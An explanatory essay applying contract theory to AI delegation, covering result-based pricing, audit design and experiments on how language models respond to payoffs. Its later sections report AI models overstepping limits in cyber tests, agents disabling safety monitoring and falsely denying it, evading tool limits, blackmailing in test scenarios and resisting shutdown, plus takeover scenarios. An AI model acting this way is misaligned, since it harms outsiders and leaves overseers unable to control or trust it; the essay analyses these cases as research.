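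To see whether a provider would find these choices without knowing the curves, Sreenivas and Larson trained a simple learning program by trial and error. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program received a random share, picked a model and one of 21 token budgets, and answered 16 questions. The next table shows the share at which it learned to switch models on MATH.

| Pairing on MATH | Predicted threshold | Learned threshold |
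|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 |
| Gemma E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | above 1 | always uses the cheap model |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | none | always uses the strong model |

In the last pairing, the strong model is the better choice at every share because it uses far fewer tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the six learned thresholds differed from the predictions by 0 to 16 percent, and the program again chose correctly in the two cases without a threshold. A second program played the customer for 3,000 rounds, trying 21 shares against the trained provider. With the two Llama models, it settled close to the predicted best share.

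Even small errors like these can substantially reduce what the customer gets. If the customer offers the predicted 0.367 to a provider that switches at 0.409, the provider uses the 1B model and the customer gets 30.0. An offer of 0.41 would have brought the customer 42.3. A customer who relies on such a calculation should therefore offer somewhat more than the predicted amount.

The experiment is also a fairly easy test for the theory to pass. Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves, mostly to ensure that a threshold would exist, so the results don't show that real prices create one. They also gave the provider's learning program the mathematical form of the predicted profits. A program without this help behaved similarly but took longer to learn.

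### Checking closely only when it pays

Sreenivas and Larson's main model assumes that checking the results is free, but a careful check may cost far more than the answer. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies customers who run a cheap check first and use its result to decide whether to pay for a better one.

In one of their examples, a provider can answer questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. A cheap check tests whether the answer has at least 250 characters. For $0.30, a person can instead compare the answer with a reference answer, and an answer that beats the reference is worth $2. An answer from GPT-4o mini is worth $0.88 on average. An answer from GPT-4o is worth $1.08 on average and costs the provider about 0.4 cents more.

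GPT-4o adds only $0.20 of value over GPT-4o mini, so a customer would do better to accept the weaker model than to pay $0.30 to check each answer. Paying by length alone can't get the provider to use GPT-4o, because GPT-4o mini writes long answers slightly more often. The best contract pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further, and $0.47 for a short answer if a check shows that it beats the reference. Only 11 percent of GPT-4o's answers are short, so the checks cost an average of about $0.03 per answer (0.11 × $0.30).

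| What the customer checks | Model used | Value of answer | Cost of checks | Payment | Customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | GPT-4o mini | $0.88 | 0 | almost 0 | $0.88 |
| Every answer | GPT-4o | $1.08 | $0.30 | $0.02 | $0.76 |
| Short answers only | GPT-4o | $1.08 | $0.03 | $0.05 | $1.00 |

The adaptive contract earns 14 percent more than the best alternative. It was strictly better in about 90 percent of the samples when Saig and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions. Its advantage shrinks if good answers are worth so little that no check is worthwhile, or so much that the customer should check everything.

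Sometimes the customer should test further when the first results are bad. In another example, the customer wants a provider to fix software bugs with GPT-5, which succeeds 65 percent of the time. The customer starts with two tests and can then run eight more. If tests are cheap, it should run the extra ones when both initial tests succeed. If they are more expensive, it should run them only when both fail. With GPT-5, both fail 12 percent of the time and both succeed 42 percent of the time, so the customer pays for fewer extra tests if it runs them only after two failures.

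A customer could also check answers at random. Checking one answer in ten and multiplying the payments for checked answers by ten leaves the provider's expected pay unchanged and cuts the cost of checking by 90 percent. In theory, the customer could always save more by checking less often and raising the payments further, so there is no best contract. Few providers would accept a tiny chance of a huge payment, and they couldn't easily tell whether the customer was checking as often as it had promised. Saig and colleagues therefore study contracts in which a check can only reduce the payment, and contracts in which the customer makes no promise about how often it will check. Random checks can still save money under either restriction, but the savings are limited.

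### Paying the people who label data

AI developers also pay people to compare pairs of answers, and use their choices to train models. An annotator who is tired or bored may pick at random. The developer can't simply mark the choices right or wrong, because careful people often disagree about which answer is better.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suppose an annotator judges a fraction η of the pairs carefully and guesses the rest. The developer can compare the annotator's choices with an expert's, or show the annotator some pairs twice and compare the two choices. With either method, two choices match with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how informative the check is.

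If careful annotators and experts both split 70 to 30 on a typical pair, c is only 0.16, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one who guesses. If careful annotators nearly always repeat their own choices, c may be 0.98, and a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 99 percent of the time, while guessing still gives 50 percent. Liu and colleagues estimate that, on three of four real datasets, even an ideal expert would need to examine between 100 and 500 choices to assess one annotator reliably.

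They then compare two ways of paying an annotator who dislikes risk. A binary contract pays a bonus if enough of the checked choices match, and a linear contract pays in proportion to the share that match. In both cases, the developer earns less than it would if it could see η directly. With n checks, this shortfall is of order 1/√(n log n) under the best binary contract and 1/n under the best linear one. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 therefore divides the linear contract's shortfall by 100, but the binary contract's by only about 14. No other kind of contract reduces the shortfall at a faster rate than the linear one.

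The bonus does worse because it rewards extra care strongly only near the pass mark. The annotator aims a little above the mark and sometimes misses it through bad luck, and the developer has to compensate for that risk. An earlier result favored bonuses, with a shortfall that shrank exponentially as the developer added checks, but it assumed the annotator chooses among a few fixed levels of quality. An annotator who can be slightly less careful on any given day doesn't fit that assumption. If the annotator doesn't mind risk and payments are unrestricted, a linear contract has no shortfall, however few choices the developer checks.

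Improving the checks helps as much as adding more of them. Under a linear contract, the shortfall is inversely proportional to n times c²/(1 − c²η²). If the ideal η is 0.9, one repeated pair reduces the shortfall as much as about 165 expert checks in the example above. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that careless people guess at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would match their own choices on every repeated pair without reading the answers, so a developer should probably keep some expert checks.

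### Evaluations that both sides can trust

All these contracts need a result that someone can verify. Unit tests can check code, and known solutions can check mathematics, but a summary of medical records has no such test. For such tasks, customers often use another language model as a judge. If the judge makes only random mistakes, the customer can compensate by paying more. In the example with pass rates of 80 and 60 percent, a judge that gives the wrong verdict 20 percent of the time changes the observed rates to 68 and 56 percent. The payment for a pass rises from 5 cents to 8.3, and the average payment from 4 cents to 5.7. But if the judge favors confident or long answers, a higher payment gives the provider a stronger reason to produce them.

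The provider must also be unable to tell which requests are part of the evaluation. Otherwise it can use the strong model for the test questions and the cheap one for everything else. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists this among the ways to escape an audit. Grading a random sample of ordinary requests is safer.

Neither the customer nor the provider should have sole control of the grades. A customer who pays only for answers that pass saves money by failing good ones, and a provider that grades its own answers can pass bad ones. The two can agree on tests that both can rerun, or hire a third party to do the grading. Some business results are easy to verify but also depend on the customer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen report that Amazon's guidance suggests paying a recruitment system one amount for each candidate it successfully screens and another for each successful hire. Under that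 contract, a company that froze hiring would owe only the screening payments, however good the candidates were.

Even a customer with a good test may be unable to get such a contract. Velasevic and colleagues assume the customer can set the terms, alone or together with others, but most customers accept a provider's standard prices. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results. If providers compete mainly on performance, charging for computation may remain the norm.

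## AI models as agents: how they respond to incentives and instructions

A provider wants money, so it uses a better model when the contract makes that profitable. The model has no use for money, but its developer can still offer it something like a contract, such as a payoff stated in its prompt, a reward in training, or more computing time and wider permissions after good work. Results about contracts apply to such offers only if the model resembles the agent in the theory. That agent has stable preferences, responds to payment, gains little from actions that harm the principal, and can rely on the principal's promises. The principal can also calculate a minimum for the agent's payoff.

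In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task that involved a conflict with the principal. Both models overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior more when the experimenters changed who knew what, while GPT-4, the more capable model, stuck more rigidly to what it had learned in training. Both models are long out of date, but the result was an early sign that a more capable model need not behave more like the agent in principal-agent theory.

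### A share of the team's reward

Malenfant (2026) tests this more precisely in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Two agents each have to choose an option. One of each agent's options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To do so, it must pay for a query and give up a reward for a task of its own. In the main test, a script plays the partner, so the team succeeds if and only if the tested model makes the query.

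Team success is worth 1 in total, and the tested model gets a share α of it. A query costs k and forfeits a reward of 0.35. The model also gets 0.15 for its own correct choice, whatever it does. Its payoff is therefore 0.15 + α − k if it queries and 0.50 if it doesn't, so querying pays when

α > 0.35 + k.

This is a linear contract for a job that produces 1 and costs the agent 0.35 + k. Malenfant tried nine query costs, collected 3,015 decisions from each model, and estimated the share at which each model queried half the time. For three models, the estimate was close to the predicted share.

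| Model | Average error of the prediction | Queries if α is 0.05 too low | Queries if α is exactly at the boundary | Queries if α is 0.05 above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

The models differ most when they should be indifferent. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what suits the principal, which is true of Opus but not of Nemotron. Suppose the query cost is 0.10 and the principal keeps whatever the model doesn't get. If these rates hold at that cost, a share of exactly 0.45 earns the principal 0.55 on average from Opus, 0.38 from Sol and less than 0.02 from Nemotron. A share of 0.50 earns about 0.50 from any of them. A principal who doesn't know how a model breaks ties should therefore pay slightly more than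 the calculated minimum, as with the tuned contracts for human agents.

Two other models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, queried more than half the time at every share. Fable queried in 97.9 percent of the decisions in which querying lowered its own payoff. It queried only 4.7 percentage points more often at high shares than at low ones, compared with 23.1 points for Muse. All five models identified the choice with the higher payoff at least 99.7 percent of the time, so a misunderstanding of the numbers does not explain these results. In some of their written explanations, Fable and Opus acknowledged the loss but put the partner's safety first. Many people would welcome that, but it means that a principal can hardly steer Fable by changing its share.

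None of the models received a real reward. Their payoff was a number that the prompt instructed them to maximize, so the precise switching by Sol, Opus and Nemotron may only show that they can follow such an instruction. For a model, this kind of contract is hard to distinguish from a written instruction.

### A promised bonus

The other way to offer payment in a prompt is to keep the task unchanged and promise a reward for doing it well. Su (2026) tested this in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* on 60 office tasks whose answers a program could check, such as finding a free slot in several people's calendars or filtering a table. Half the runs used a neutral prompt. In the other half, the prompt added a competition and the message "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

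Su also varied the resources. In the basic setup, a small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made one attempt at each task. In the richer setup, the more valuable tasks went to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a larger reasoning budget. Every task also got an outside check and, after a failure, a second attempt. The costs below are in units of 1,000 small-model tokens, assuming the stronger model costs four times as much per token.

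| Setup | Prompt | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Neutral | 90% | 0.82 |
| Basic | Promised bonus | 87% | 0.88 |
| Richer | Neutral | 100% | 3.96 |
| Richer | Promised bonus | 100% | 3.71 |

With the promise, the small model solved two fewer of the 60 tasks than with the neutral prompt, a difference that chance easily explains (p = 0.62). But the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit, because the model failed only six tasks with the neutral prompt. Even if it had solved five of those with the promise and failed no new ones, the result would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold, since a five-to-zero split occurs by chance 6 percent of the time.

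The bonus was also fictional. Su argues that a real incentive must be something the principal can set, must depend on a verified result, and must change what the agent can do or get. A sentence in a prompt meets none of these conditions. So the experiment suggests that mentioning a bonus doesn't help much, but it can't show how a model would respond to a bonus it could use.

The richer setup solved more tasks, but it also added a different model, a check on the work and a chance to retry. Any of these could explain the gain, which did not come from an agent responding to a contract. Each additional task solved took about 31,000 small-model tokens, compared with about 900 for an average success in the basic setup.

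Su measures how much behavior responds to the contract with an elasticity, the percentage change in the return (the value produced per unit of cost) when one term of the contract changes by 1 percent. In a simulation, raising the bonus rate by half increased the return by only 1.7 percent, within the margin of error. Cutting the agent's permissions from an average level of 3.6 to 1, on a scale from 0 to 4, reduced it by 75 percent. But Su wrote the simulated agent's response to incentives into the program, so these figures illustrate the method and don't measure any actual model. When nobody checked the simulated agent's work, a third of its claims of success were false. The real models made at most one false claim in 60 tasks, but the tasks were short and the models may have expected a check.

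### Whether the preferences are stable

A principal can learn an agent's response function only if the agent keeps responding in the same way. Malenfant also had each model play the complete game with a copy of itself instead of the scripted partner. If both copies query, each gets 0.65 − k, where k is the amount deducted for querying. If neither does, each gets 0.35, because both then choose the unsafe option, which looks best. A pair that chose jointly would therefore stop querying once k passed 0.30, but a selfish player who expected its partner to query anyway would stop at 0.15.

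Sol behaved roughly like one member of a pair that chooses jointly. It queried 99 percent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 percent at 0.30 and 4 percent at 0.40. Fable queried only 56 percent of the time when queries were free, and 6 percent at a cost of 0.15. Yet with the scripted partner, Fable nearly always gave up its own reward to protect the other case. A single fixed set of preferences can't easily explain both results. Fable may have doubted that its copy would do its part, but a query would have helped the copy either way.

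Opus was inconsistent even within the test with the scripted partner. It queried in 46 percent of the decisions where querying lowered its payoff, but in only 15 percent of those where the loss was just 0.05, so it must have queried more often when the loss was larger. Raising such a model's share of output can reduce the work it does, but the methods for learning the best share assume that this never happens.

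Optimizing a prompt can change a model's behavior more drastically. Malenfant used GEPA, an automatic method that rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. With the optimized prompt, Muse's team success in the complete game rose from 22 to 100 percent, while its use of queries fell from 51 to 0.3 percent. The unsafe option always had the highest visible value in the games used for optimization, so Muse could succeed by avoiding that option without using queries. In Carroll's terms, Muse had found a free action that the principal hadn't listed. But team success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to visible value, and to zero when the unsafe option always had the lowest value.

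Malenfant's remedy is to optimize on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and to credit each query according to the difference it makes. Muse and Opus then resumed querying and succeeded whichever option was unsafe. This follows the old advice to reward evidence that the agent did the right thing, not just a good result.

A model's behavior can also change with the length of a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access until it had built new tests and closer monitoring. A principal who has measured a model's responses in short tasks may therefore know little about its responses in long ones.

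### A floor under the agent's payoff

Carroll's guarantee for a contract that pays the agent a share of output assumes that the agent never accepts less than it would get from a known action. In Malenfant's test with free queries, a model with a share of 0.60 would have a net gain of 0.25 from querying. If the model never accepted less than that, Carroll's formula would guarantee the principal (0.4/0.6) × 0.25, or about 0.17, even if the model could take actions the principal didn't know about.

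Fable and Opus often accepted a lower payoff than they could have had. For example, with a query cost of 0.10 and a share of 0.25, a model that queries ends up 0.20 worse off than one that doesn't. The principal benefits from that sacrifice in this game, but a model that gives up 0.20 for a purpose the principal likes might do the same for one the principal dislikes. Allowing for that possibility reduces the principal's guaranteed payoff from 0.17 to about 0.03.

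Principal-agent theory often includes limited liability, a cap on what the agent can lose, and this applies to an AI model in an extreme form. A model owns nothing, so nobody can fine it for damage or sell it the whole project. A developer can give it a negative reward in training, which may change its later behavior but doesn't compensate anyone. The customer may, however, be able to recover losses from the provider.

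### What a model might gain from harm

In Carroll's model, no contract guarantees anything if a harmful action can benefit the agent enough. For an AI system, that benefit doesn't have to resemble stolen money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organizations.

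The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. The 21 percent rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. Even under these test conditions, with only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent.

In September 2026, Anthropic examined other incidents from cybersecurity tests. Its models kept working on the assigned exercise, though they sometimes tried to stop it, and they never tried to conceal evidence. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The model's gain from these actions seems to have been progress on its task. This looks like the problem of a teacher paid a bonus for test scores, since the exercise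 had a clear measure of success that did not count damage to outsiders.

Some misbehavior doesn't serve the task at all. Anthropic also describes models that acted on their own motivations and against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. In its earlier tests, models blackmailed people in invented scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios. Such a motivation is a private benefit in Carroll's sense. The principal needs an upper limit on that benefit to calculate a guarantee, and there is no obvious way to find one.

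### Plain instructions that agents read too widely

Most people who use AI agents say what they want done without mentioning payoffs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it later treated this as a reason to suppress alerts to the security team. The other was moving a program to a new system and removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it hadn't.

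Anthropic published its own cases the same month in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some agents exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or accessed data that required a token or a fee. Others used link-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and the cases much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

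Delegation theory assumes that an agent stays inside its permitted set. In these cases, the agent was able to do more than the principal meant to permit, and it took some of those extra actions. A written prohibition doesn't remove an action from the agent's choices, so Su recommends enforcing permissions in the software that connects an agent to its tools, as well as in the prompt. This is sensible, but the link shorteners show that software limits can have gaps too.

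The person who gave the message instruction presumably knew how it should affect the search, but had no reason to think about how it would affect a later repair. When an agent works for a long time, any instruction can affect tasks that its author never considered. A principal who tests the agent's response to each instruction separately will miss these effects.

The disclosures leave open several explanations for the agents' behavior. An agent may misunderstand how far an instruction extends, in which case clearer wording should help. It may understand the limit but give too much weight to finishing the task, which calls for different training. Or it may be trying to avoid monitoring, in which case the principal needs the precautions for a hostile agent. OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". A misunderstanding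 could explain the removed monitor more easily than the false denial, unless the agent was also confused about what it had done. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, which may help distinguish these explanations.

These case descriptions also don't show how common such behavior is. Two incidents in ten thousand tasks would justify much stronger restrictions than two in ten million, and a company can count only the incidents it detects.

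### Promises to a model

Contracts and menus work only if the agent expects the principal to honor them. Unlike a supplier, a model can't go to court over a broken promise, and its developer can rewrite its prompt, erase its memory or replace it at any time. Prompts that promise imaginary bonuses give a model even less reason to believe later promises.

Su proposes making an agent's future resources and permissions depend on verified results when it works for the same person over a long period. Suppose each success earns the agent 20. Careful work costs it 10 and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while careless work costs 2 and succeeds 60 percent of the time. The agent nets 8 per period on average from careful work and 10 from careless work, so its only reason to be careful is to protect its future earnings. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next period relative to the current one, and suppose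 the first failure ends the arrangement. Careful work is then worth 8/(1 − 0.9δ) in total, and careless work 10/(1 − 0.6δ). The agent prefers careful work if δ is above about 0.48.

Su's formula gives a threshold of only 0.2 for these numbers. It assumes that careless work always ends the arrangement and careful work never does, which is impossible when the principal sees only successes and failures. The corrected threshold makes it harder to replace a large enough bonus with the prospect of future work.

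Su suggests that memory and continuity can raise δ, but has not measured it in a real model. In the simulation, removing the value of future work changed the return by only 0.1 percent, because other incentives were already strong enough. Su also acknowledges a danger in raising δ, since an agent that works hard to protect its future has a reason to resist a reset or a shutdown.

### Whether agency theory is evidence about AI risk

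Doubts about these assumptions also affect an older dispute. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or fewer complaints to the police. In that future, the measures gradually diverge from what people want, and some systems seek influence for themselves until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this was a claim about agency failure, and that he knew of nothing in the large literature on the subject that supported it.

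Hanson finds it plausible that the principal's gains and the losses from imperfect delegation both grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated. He points out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find limited losses. He also imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer ones. Anyone who thinks AI is radically different should therefore have to argue for that view.

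The proportional losses are a guess about typical cases. The point about rationality is stronger, but it conflates two kinds of intelligence. A perfectly rational agent picks the best action from a list, and in most models the principal knows the list. A more capable AI may also find actions that nobody listed. In the running example from Carroll's model, one such action cut the principal's payoff from 75 to 3.75.

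Hanson could answer that a principal who offers a share of 1/2 can count on 25 whatever else the agent discovers. That guarantee holds only because output in that model never falls below zero. Suppose the agent also has a free action that produces 100 with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise causes a loss of 1,000, none of which the agent bears. The agent nets 30 on average from this gamble and only 25 from the productive action, so it takes the gamble, and the principal loses 370 on average. The modest losses in such models therefore depend partly on an assumption about how bad outcomes can get.

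In a 2020 response to Hanson, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argued that Christiano's scenario doesn't require unusually large rents, and Christiano told them he agreed. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, save them, and later use the wealth to gain influence. Economists can use agency models to estimate how much an agent earns, but not what it does with the money afterwards. This argument seems right, and it removes much of the conflict between Christiano's scenario and the literature. But the scenario does require AI systems that can keep what they earn, whereas the owners of today's systems would normally collect any rent.

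They also considered the fear that an AI system might cause a catastrophe through an action its designers never thought of. Most agency models exclude this possibility because the principal is assumed to know every possible action. Carroll's model allows for unknown actions, but it still needs a limit on the damage. Carlier and Davidson doubted that better models would help, since the models' conclusions would follow directly from the assumptions made about the unknown action. For example, the loss of 370 follows directly from assuming that the gamble exists, and no theory of contracts can establish whether it does.

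They consulted several contract theorists but found only two papers with models in which the agent reasons better than the principal. They added that agency models are brittle, so a result about one situation may not hold in a slightly different one. The tuned contracts in Dütting and colleagues' example are brittle in this way. Guarantees for contracts that give the agent a share of output hold up much better under small errors, so the criticism applies less to work on those contracts.

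Hanson objected that his claim was only about who had the burden of argument, and that people can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. He added that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it mattered. Hanson is right that the general complaint about assumptions is too easy to make, but Carlier and Davidson had named specific features of the AI case that the models leave out, and a large literature without those features is weak evidence about them. Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument on the narrower question of whether agency theory shows that AI risk is small. They did not show that the risk is large, and they still thought new models could help estimate the rents that AI systems might earn.

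The dispute has since shifted from catastrophic risk to the engineering of AI systems. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which one AI model hands out subtasks to others. They argue that the supervising model lacks information because each model works from its own limited text, its objectives are hard to read from its parameters, and its reasoning may be partly or wholly hidden. They also argue that models can acquire goals that conflict with the supervisor's, and cite simulations in which models misbehaved after learning that they might be replaced.

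The claim about hidden information is convincing, since it follows from how such systems work. The evidence of conflicting goals comes largely from artificial situations, so it shows that conflict is possible but not how often it arises between a supervisor and its subordinates. Rauba and colleagues also treat hidden information as harmless when goals agree, but an agent that shares its supervisor's goals can still do damage by misreading an instruction, and the supervisor may not notice.

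A bonus can get a miner to work hard when the mine's owner can't watch, because the miner wants money. It isn't clear what would take the place of money for a language model. Checks on results and limits on permissions don't depend on the model valuing a reward, so engineers can probably borrow those from agency theory with more confidence than bonuses.
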